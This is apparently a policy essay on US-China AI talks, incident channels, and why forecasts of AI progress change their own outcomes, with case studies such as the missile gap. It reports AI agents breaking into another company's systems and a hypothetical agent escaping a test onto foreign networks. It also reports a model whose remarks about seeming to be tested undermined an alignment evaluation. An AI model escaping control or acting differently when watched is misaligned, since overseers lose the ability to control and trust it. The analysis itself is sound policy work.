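American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's access to technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

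In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already stated this policy in 2022, but it was apparently new for China. The affirmation included no provision for verification, and neither country would let the other inspect its nuclear command system.

Scientists and former officials have also met unofficially. In Beijing in March 2024, Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among those who signed a list of "red lines", including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Another signatory, Xue Lan, chaired a committee that advised the Chinese government on AI governance, so the list could easily reach officials, though this does not show that it changed an official position.

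### The agreement of September 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine. AI was already on the agenda. On 24 July the Chinese foreign ministry said it wanted to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI, according to a headline listed in National Business Daily's (每经网) *外交部：愿继续同美方维护好落实好两国元首重要共识* (2026).

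The next talks took place within trade negotiations, when US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York in the week of Xi's return visit. The Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva meeting had been part of a separate process. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

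Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards the White House published its list of results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and CCTV News (央视新闻) published the Chinese government's list as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The table compares the two lists' statements on AI, using press accounts for the American text.

| | White House | Chinese government |
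|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | China–US AI dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | November | November |
| Incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed; uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI |

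The two lists differ only in what they call AI. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that both leaders had adopted the term. Researchers usually keep it for systems far more capable than people. This difference in meaning could matter if officials have to decide which failures belong in an incident channel.

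The leaders also described their positions differently. Hours before they met, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. According to China's account of the meeting, Xi called for joint work to prevent misuse, and Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity". Stan (2026) noted in *‘Always under human control’* that the White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so the remark attributed to Trump at the meeting comes from the Chinese version.

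According to Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a person involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations said time had been so short that the two countries left specific problems for November. Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account linked to Chinese state television. It listed three subjects for that exchange:

- a common way to classify AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control;
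- rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report;
- a place for AI in wider exchanges, with China participating fully and more countries having a say.

### The missing November result

There is no public confirmation that the November exchange took place as planned. Sputnik's Chinese service (俄罗斯卫星通讯社) reported on 11 November, in *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), that Bessent had told an American audience the two countries had begun a new round of AI dialogue and were building a direct channel for prompt warnings. He may have meant a meeting or only the preparations for one. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. By 5 December neither government had published a date, a list of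 participants or a result.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen, where China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit on 18 and 19 November. In public, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

The main reported result came from Bessent, who told CNBC in a television interview on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but also much vaguer. A person can be "involved" by approving every shot or just by switching on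 a missile defence system that then fires automatically. Eight days later, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December, according to *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) from the National Committee on United States-China Relations (NCUSCR). Bessent, the official in charge, announced the new round to the committee's members. The committee also runs unofficial dialogues, so people involved in them have at least had contact with him.

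### What moved the two governments

Trade has the best-documented connection to the agreement. Bessent and He were already negotiating tariffs, and their meetings gave the two governments a place to discuss AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September package also included lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, a two-month extension of the trade truce and continued work on American access to Chinese rare earths.

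Roytburg said Xi's main requests included looser American controls on advanced chips. China therefore had a reason to present AI as a field for cooperation, whatever it thought about the danger. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which would support an argument against chip controls as well as for safety talks. But the published terms do not show that either side traded a concession on AI for one on tariffs or chips.

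The talks have so far continued despite new disputes. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked whether this would affect the Shenzhen meeting, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman criticised "closed and exclusive" groups but said the two sides were still in contact (Zeng (曾) (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). China did not threaten to suspend the AI dialogue, which suggests that it did not want the dialogue only as a bargaining chip, though it may have been saving the threat for later.

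The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, probably influenced what the two sides agreed more than whether they talked. An incident channel is an obvious response to it, and Yuyuan Tantian cited the escape of an AI model as an example of what each side would need to report. But China was already citing a leaders' consensus on AI on 24 July, and Trump and Xi could only have reached one that year at their meeting in May, before the break-in. The Chinese list of results does not mention the incident. Governments also set up warning channels for many other dangers, and the two sides agreed at the same summit to complete a memorandum on military crisis communications.

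Each side could draw a lesson from the incident. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that safeguards in closed American models had stopped his team from using them for defence, so the team had turned to an open model from China. His account supported the Chinese case for sharing AI openly. For American officials, the incident showed that a company's own tests could become a security problem for others. Showing that either lesson affected the negotiations would require internal records or an official's explanation of the proposal from that time.

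AI companies were also issuing warnings. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was slowing development too. Both spoke to the Security Council on 23 September, and Amodei asked for a global alert system. The American proposal for incident notices seems to predate those speeches, since Bessent and He had met earlier that week. The companies may have lobbied officials in private, but not all of their public arguments favoured cooperation. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

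There is less evidence that scientific reports influenced the talks. The UN panel published its brief on the incident two days before Xi arrived, and Bengio told the Security Council that AI must remain "under our control". Roytburg noticed that Xi used nearly the same words at the White House the next day. But a Chinese government committee had already written in 2021 that AI should always remain under human control. Xue Lan chaired that committee, so scholars may well have influenced the official language, but years before the international reports existed.

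American politics helps explain why the agreement was so modest. Earlier in September, Trump had called fears about AI a hoax, and he told the UN that week that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Four days after Xi left, the White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies rather than regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A dialogue with China did not require Trump to change these positions, because it placed no limits on American companies and kept the UN out.

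The offer of an incident channel was still a real change in the American position, because the Geneva talks had produced nothing like it. But there is no evidence that a finding about AI changed what Trump or Xi believed.

### What the two sides do not yet share

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI risk but have not announced a joint statement on how large it is. They have no agreed estimate of what each country's best models can do, no test of dangerous abilities that both governments accept, and no published joint forecast of AI progress. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes strong joint action difficult.

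The incident channel has no published threshold for sending a warning. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in one country, and the government there thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the agent has reached foreign networks. It would warn its rival if its threshold were 10 percent, but not if it were 30 percent. If the threshold is 30 percent and the rival assumes it is 10, the rival will take silence to mean that the risk is below 10 percent, less than half the first government's estimate. A low threshold, however, leads to more false alarms. If the estimates are accurate, nine out of ten warnings sent at exactly 10 percent will be false, and the other side may start to ignore them.

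Even with a clear threshold, a government might not want to send the warning, because it would be admitting a failure and might reveal what its most advanced systems can do or which of its defences had failed. The other side might also not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert.

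A warning system also helps only after something has gone wrong. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin (财新网) that the two countries should next discuss what developers should have to do before they release a powerful system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). Such requirements would be harder to agree on than a telephone line because both governments would have to regulate their own companies, which the Trump administration has said it would prefer not to do.

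## Why a forecast of AI progress differs from a physical finding

If the United States and China published a joint forecast of how fast AI will progress, companies, investors and governments would act on it, and their actions could speed AI up or slow it down. Such a forecast is reflexive, meaning that publishing it changes the probability or date of what it predicts. By contrast, the yield of the 1988 Shagan explosion was fixed before anyone calculated it, so officials' beliefs about it could not change it.

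### Predictions that change their own outcome

The American sociologist Robert Merton made the idea famous in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent, and their rush to withdraw their savings ruins it. A prediction about Halley's comet, by contrast, does not change its orbit. Merton also applied the idea to war. If two nations are convinced that they will fight, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones. Their stocks of weapons grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. In a footnote he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", where people react to a prediction in ways that stop it from coming true.

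A published forecast can be correct even if people react to it, as Herbert Simon, writing about election polls in 1954, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that such reactions made accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sums up the 1954 argument as p = R(P), where P is the published prediction, p is the outcome, and R describes how people react. The prediction is correct when R(P) = P.

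Suppose a pollster predicts a candidate's share of the vote, from 0 to 100 percent. A prediction of 0 can't be too high, and a prediction of 100 can't be too low. If the result changes smoothly as the prediction changes, at least one prediction in that range must come true.

The proof shows that a correct prediction exists, but forecasters still have to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that they would need to know how people react, including how far people will believe them. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a market with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

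### A forecast that moves its own date

Suppose forecasters announce that some AI capability is F years away, and that shorter forecasts attract investment, so the capability actually arrives in 2 + 0.6F years. If shorter forecasts instead frightened governments into restraint, it would arrive in 8 − 0.6F years.

| Forecast (years) | Actual delay if forecasts attract investment | Actual delay if forecasts prompt restraint |
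|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

In each world, only a forecast of 5 years comes true, so a correct forecast doesn't reveal which world the forecasters live in. Compared with a forecast of 5 years, a forecast of 3 years brings the capability forward by 1.2 years in the investment world and delays it by 1.2 years in the world of restraint. The 3-year forecast therefore looks nearly right in the investment world and badly wrong in the world of restraint.

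The forecast that comes true also depends on how much investors trust it. Suppose they act on the average of the forecast, F, and their own guess of 10 years. The delay in the investment world becomes 5 + 0.3F, and the forecast that comes true is now about 7.1 years.

Forecasters could try to correct themselves by watching what happens and revising. If they start at 3 years and each time announce the delay that their last forecast would have produced, their next forecasts in the investment world are 3.8, 4.28 and 4.57, gradually approaching 5. With restraint, the forecasts rise to 6.2, fall to 4.28 and also settle near 5. They converge because changing the forecast by one year moves the actual date by only 0.6 years. If it moved the date by 1.2 years in the opposite direction, the forecasts would swing further from 5 each time, going from 3 to 7.4, 2.1 and 8.5.

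Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this kind of revision in machine learning, where a system's predictions often affect the people it makes predictions about. They call a predictor performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it helped cause gives no reason to change it, and they worked out when repeated retraining leads to a stable predictor. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that learning algorithms can reach stability in a much wider range of cases. But these methods rely on many rounds of prediction and outcome. A lender can learn from thousands of loans, but forecasters can observe the first arrival of a particular AI capability only once.

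Real reactions may also be uneven. Suppose any forecast of 4 years or less sets off an all-out race, and the capability arrives in 3 years. After any forecast of 8 years or more, nobody hurries, and the capability takes 9 years. In between, each extra year in the forecast adds a year and a half to the delay. Forecasts of 3, 6 and 9 years would then all come true. The 6-year forecast is unstable, because a forecast even slightly below it produces a delay shorter than the forecast, and successive revisions fall to 3. The forecasts of 3 and 9 years are stable, and a panel could honestly publish either. Scientific evidence can't settle which to choose, so the panel's choice is in effect a policy decision about whether to have a race.

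Palacio-Vera's model includes "trackers", people who do whatever they expect others to do. A government that would race only because it expects its rival to race is a tracker.

If reactions to a forecast change abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose an AI capability would take 3 years if governments did nothing, but they respond to any forecast below 4 years by banning the research, so that it takes 10. Any forecast below 4 years is then too short, and any other is too long. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can still be right on average by choosing their forecast partly at random. Here, they would forecast just under 4 years one time in seven and 4 years otherwise, and the capability would take 4 years on average. But no single forecast would come true, so the method is useless to a government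 that wants one report. Perdomo also stresses that predictions can be right on average without explaining any of the variation in outcomes.

Nobody has measured how strongly forecasts affect AI progress. The effect could be small, since companies also have commercial reasons to expand, and their growing revenue pays for more computing power regardless of forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

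### The missile gap

A Cold War forecast shows how an estimate of a rival's progress can feed an arms build-up. In 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, tended to give the highest estimates. Eisenhower doubted that the United States was falling behind, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 flights, which he was unwilling to reveal. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" and won the presidency in 1960.

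By September 1961 satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four. Kennedy had already sped up American missile production, and he did not reverse that decision. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, besides those on submarines, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

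Robert McNamara, the defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, said in a 1967 speech that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. He also thought the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

The Soviet Union came nowhere near the forecast 500 missiles by 1962, but the forecast probably helped to create a Soviet force of that size later. It was not the only cause, since Eisenhower had already planned hundreds of American missiles, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave Moscow a separate reason to catch up.

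### Extrapolation without an agreed law

Nuclear winter researchers disagreed about the amount of smoke, but all used the same law for how smoke of a given optical depth dims a beam of sunlight. AI forecasters have no comparable law. They measure a trend, choose a curve to extend it, and decide what level would count as the capability in question.

The AI Futures Project, an American research group, has made more detailed forecasts than most. One of its members, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. The group's original model relied on the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that nobody knows how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. People also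 disagree about whether the trend is exponential or faster, and the two assumptions can give very different dates.

In August the group therefore added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. More methods don't necessarily provide more independent evidence. For example, several of the methods the group used in November depended on information from Anthropic.

### Tests that wear out

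The same seismometer can record a one-kiloton explosion and a 150-kiloton one, but AI tests have a ceiling, and models have been reaching it quickly. In 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. Once models reach a test's ceiling, forecasters have to switch to a harder test and decide how to compare the two.

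The American organisation METR analysed an internal Anthropic index that combines many tests. It found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Progress had sped up under all of these assumptions, but a slight increase in speed would mean something very different to a government than a near tripling.

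### Evidence behind company doors

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This motive is reasonable, and it shows that Anthropic thinks publishing evidence of progress can cause more progress. But outsiders can't check the result, and a Chinese official has even less reason than an American one to trust it.

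Full access to the evidence doesn't settle disagreements either. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and imprecise.

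Secrecy about the best models also makes forecasting harder. Companies use their strongest systems internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR needed special access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the first half of 2026. None of these companies is Chinese. Forecasters who know only the public models may underestimate the leader, and a government that suspects hidden progress may overestimate its rival, as Washington did in 1958.

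### Forecasters with something to gain

Company leaders can attract investors by promising rapid progress. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the chance that Anthropic's prediction would come true at about 6 percent. Still, a financial interest in a forecast doesn't make it wrong. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. AI researchers, the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, had mostly expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem until about 2054. By October 2026, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

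People who warn about AI may have a stake as well. The AI Futures Project published its November forecast with a call to pause or slow the most advanced AI development, and a nearer date makes that call more urgent. But the group has moved its dates both earlier and later, and it would have had little reason to move them later if it cared only about causing alarm.

### Five forecasts in 19 months

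The AI Futures Project began with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with one ending in which companies race and another in which they slow down. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner described a later forecast in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the forecast again, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made the largest revision in November.

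| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AI as capable as people, though the median forecasts are somewhat later |
| January 2026 | AI codes autonomously in the early 2030s; superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace human programmers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 |
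| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

The rows describe different capabilities, and some give only one person's view, so they don't form a single series. The group uses "superhuman AI researcher" to mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November, the group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

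METR's study was the main reason for the November revision. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 percent even in the group's most aggressive model.

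Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on other measures had moved at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the original scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. But the November update puts AI's contribution to its own development five months ahead of the scenario. A government could therefore have heard in the same year that the scenario was too fast and that it was too slow, with some evidence for each claim.

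An annual report would have missed this revision or come out just before it. The climate panel's assessments take several years, which does little harm when the basic physics stays the same. Even a quicker project can struggle to keep up with AI. The European think tank CFG worked on a set of AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and had to keep updating them as it wrote.

Two days after the revision, the Chinese site Phoenix (凤凰网) explained it in detail in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), including METR's ranges and the redactions. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) told American defence readers that superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. Officials on both sides could therefore read the same forecast and wonder how the other side would react.

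### What the sceptics say

The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, and then changed his mind about what they implied. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes several objections:

- METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as a major cause, but not the power used for experiments. Doubling the latter above its usual trend could make progress 1.24 times as fast, according to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.
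- Anthropic staff reported in informal polls that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI, which is hard to believe.
- When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.
- Google DeepMind seems to have caught up with its rivals without such a large boost from AI.
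- Automating AI research would not necessarily produce AI that beats experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect.

The point about experiments is strong. If AI and extra experiments deserve equal credit for the acceleration, AI's contribution falls from 1.7 to about 1.45. The comparison with OpenAI is weaker. OpenAI's researchers compared the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out whatever the older model already contributed.

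The last objection matters most to governments. METR studied whether AI is speeding up AI research at one company, and its findings can't show how quickly any speedup would lead to military or economic dominance. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about the direction of AI progress from claims about its speed and scale, which seems a fair way to read the dispute. The recent record gives good reason to expect rapid progress, but much less reason to trust forecasts that name a particular year.

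### A difference of degree

Physical forecasts can be reflexive too. Climate projections depend on future emissions, and Perdomo lists them among the predictions that affect the weather they describe by shaping policy. Estimates of nuclear winter depended on which targets would burn, and a government frightened by the estimates could have changed its targets. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued that even a machine can make reflexive predictions. His example was a gun's fire-control system, which can predict a miss and then correct its aim. Grunberg (1986) disputes this example in *Predictability and Reflexivity*.

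Some facts about AI, however, are as fixed as the yield of a past explosion. For example, a given model's score on a given test does not change when government officials read about it.

AI forecasts depend more on human decisions than physical findings do. Climate scientists can separate the politics of emissions from the physics of warming, because a given amount of carbon dioxide has the same effect on temperature whether or not anyone believes in climate change. Progress toward more capable AI depends at almost every step on what people choose to fund, build, share or hide. People can change these choices within months, while even a large cut in emissions takes decades to make much difference to the climate.

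### Forecasts with an "if"

Climate scientists deal with part of the problem by making conditional forecasts. They estimate how much warming would follow from each of several emissions pathways, without predicting which one governments will choose. AI forecasters can do the same. Suppose a panel concludes that a dangerous capability is 3 years away if the United States and China race each other, and 8 years away if both limit the computing power they use. Publishing these figures may change which policy the governments choose, but it need not make either figure wrong.

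A forecast's conditions have to cover everything that matters. If a forecast of 8 years under a computing limit leads companies to hire more researchers and find better methods, the capability could arrive sooner even though both countries respect the limit. Vague conditions also cause problems. In November, the AI Futures Project assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", two months after Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that they were slowing development. If superhuman AI researchers do not appear in 2027, people may disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition was not met.

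Conditional forecasts are least useful when the rivals doubt that the condition will be met. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each government and racing is worth 4, but a government that restrains itself while its rival secretly races gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice only if a government thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to keep its word. If each puts that chance at 30 percent, both will race even if they accept the panel's figures of 3 and 8 years, and nobody will find out whether the 8 was right. The panel could publish its own estimate of the chance, but that would be another reflexive forecast, because an official finding that the rivals will probably cheat gives each of them a reason to cheat.

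Early estimates of the missile gap had the same weakness. They were largely about what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow made a great effort, but politicians treated them as predictions of what the factories would produce. In January 1960 Eisenhower's defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that new estimates relied more on what the Soviet Union was likely to build. The estimated gap shrank, and critics accused the administration of manipulating the figures. Americans had no good way to check Soviet intentions, so many preferred to plan for what the Soviet Union could do.

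## What the earlier cases suggest for a jointly produced AI forecast

Washington and Beijing could jointly measure what current AI systems can do, estimate how much damage a failure would cause, and forecast how fast AI will progress. These are separate tasks with different precedents, though people often conflate them. Forecasting has the weakest precedent of the three.

### Measurement, damage and progress

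Measuring present AI systems most resembles the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, because publishing the result does not change what the scientists measured. Tests of an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour, are easier to repeat, because anyone can download the model and run it thousands of times, whereas the Shagan explosion happened once. But a test score does not measure a physical quantity such as explosive yield, and a model, unlike rock, may behave differently when its input reveals that it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes a case in which testers did not trust their results as evidence of a Claude 4.6 model's alignment, because the model's output so often included remarks about seeming to be in a test.

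An estimate of damage would be closer to the nuclear winter studies. Both governments could accept it without agreeing about who was ahead, and a high estimate would make failure look worse to both. But just as the amount of smoke from a nuclear war depended on secret target lists, the damage from an AI cyberattack would depend on each country's defences. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that modelling such an attack may require detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure, which few governments would give a rival. AI researchers also lack a theory for predicting damage that is comparable to the physics used to predict cooling from smoke.

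There is no good precedent for rival states jointly forecasting progress. American agencies made the missile gap estimates alone. Both European blocs accepted the RAINS model, but it predicted where sulphur would fall, which people's expectations could not affect.

A joint forecast also needs to start from an agreed account of what today's models can do. Otherwise, the two governments can't tell how much of their disagreement is about the future.

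### Two governments test the same model

Suppose the United States and China try to agree on a starting point as follows:

1. They choose an open-weight model and fix the exact version. Using one American and one Chinese model would be fairer, just as the 1988 experiment used one explosion in each country.
2. Each team writes down its tasks and scoring rules before it starts.
3. The teams test the model separately.
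4. They exchange code, instructions to the model and full logs.
5. They compare scores and change one setting at a time until they have explained the gap, or know how much of it they can't explain.
6. Only then do they test a series of older models in the same way and estimate a trend.

For example, the American team might score a model at 72 percent on 500 programming tasks and the Chinese team might score it at 60. The teams find in the logs that the Chinese software cut off long answers, and with a higher limit the score is 67. The Americans had spent weeks improving their instructions to the model, and with plain instructions their score is 69. Each score has a random error of about 2 points, so the remaining difference could easily be chance. The teams have explained the 12-point gap without either accusing the other of cheating.

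Allies have already done something similar. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

| Test | United States | Britain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.4 | 94.8 | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | 82.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 |

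In mathematics, the teams shared code and logs and traced the gap to how their software read the model's answers and limited answer length. In reading, the American team got better results from the same model because it had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining the instructions. There was no error to correct, but the teams still had to decide whether a score should describe ordinary use or the best a skilled user can achieve. For dangerous abilities the best performance matters more, since an attacker will also put effort into getting good results.

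### What the design could calibrate

The choice of tests can matter more than how carefully people run them. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI could reproduce DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty set-up is an unlikely explanation. Some of CAISI's other results suggest a better one:

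| Test | Availability | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 92% | 97% |
| PortBench (programming) | Private | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly private | 63% | 46% |

CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But DeepSeek can't check CAISI's private tests. The model may lag on them because its developers tuned it to well-known tests, or because the private tests happen to suit American models. If Chinese officials ran their own private tests on both models and found the same lag, the tuning explanation would look much stronger.

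A private test loses its value once developers can train on it. If the two sides exchanged such tests, each would have to hold some tasks back or run them in a secure environment that hides them from the other. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of such environments.

The teams could also agree on how to convert scores into time. CAISI rates models on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. It rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. If the best models gain 50 points a month, two teams whose ratings of the same model differ by 100 points will disagree by two months about how far it is behind the best models. Comparing methods on open-weight models could reduce that disagreement.

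### What it could not reveal

The design would provide little evidence about secret models. Each government could run the agreed test on its own secret models and report the score, but the other would have to trust the reported score.

Washington would also probably learn more from this design than Beijing would, because China's best-known models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are closed. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and compared it with American models whose safeguards they had switched off. Chinese officials using the public versions of those American models would see refusals where the testers saw successful attacks, and could underestimate the American lead.

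The results also show how quickly an official estimate can become outdated. American policymakers had been reassured by estimates that the US led China by 6 to 12 months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until that June, in a general comparison of text models. This suggested that much of the lead had gone. Soon afterwards, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the best recent models at cyberattacks.

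The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that on 41 browser flaws, the leading American models averaged 76 percent of the way to a full attack and took complete control in 20 cases. Kimi K3 averaged 32 percent and never took complete control. It finished all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest model did so six or seven times.

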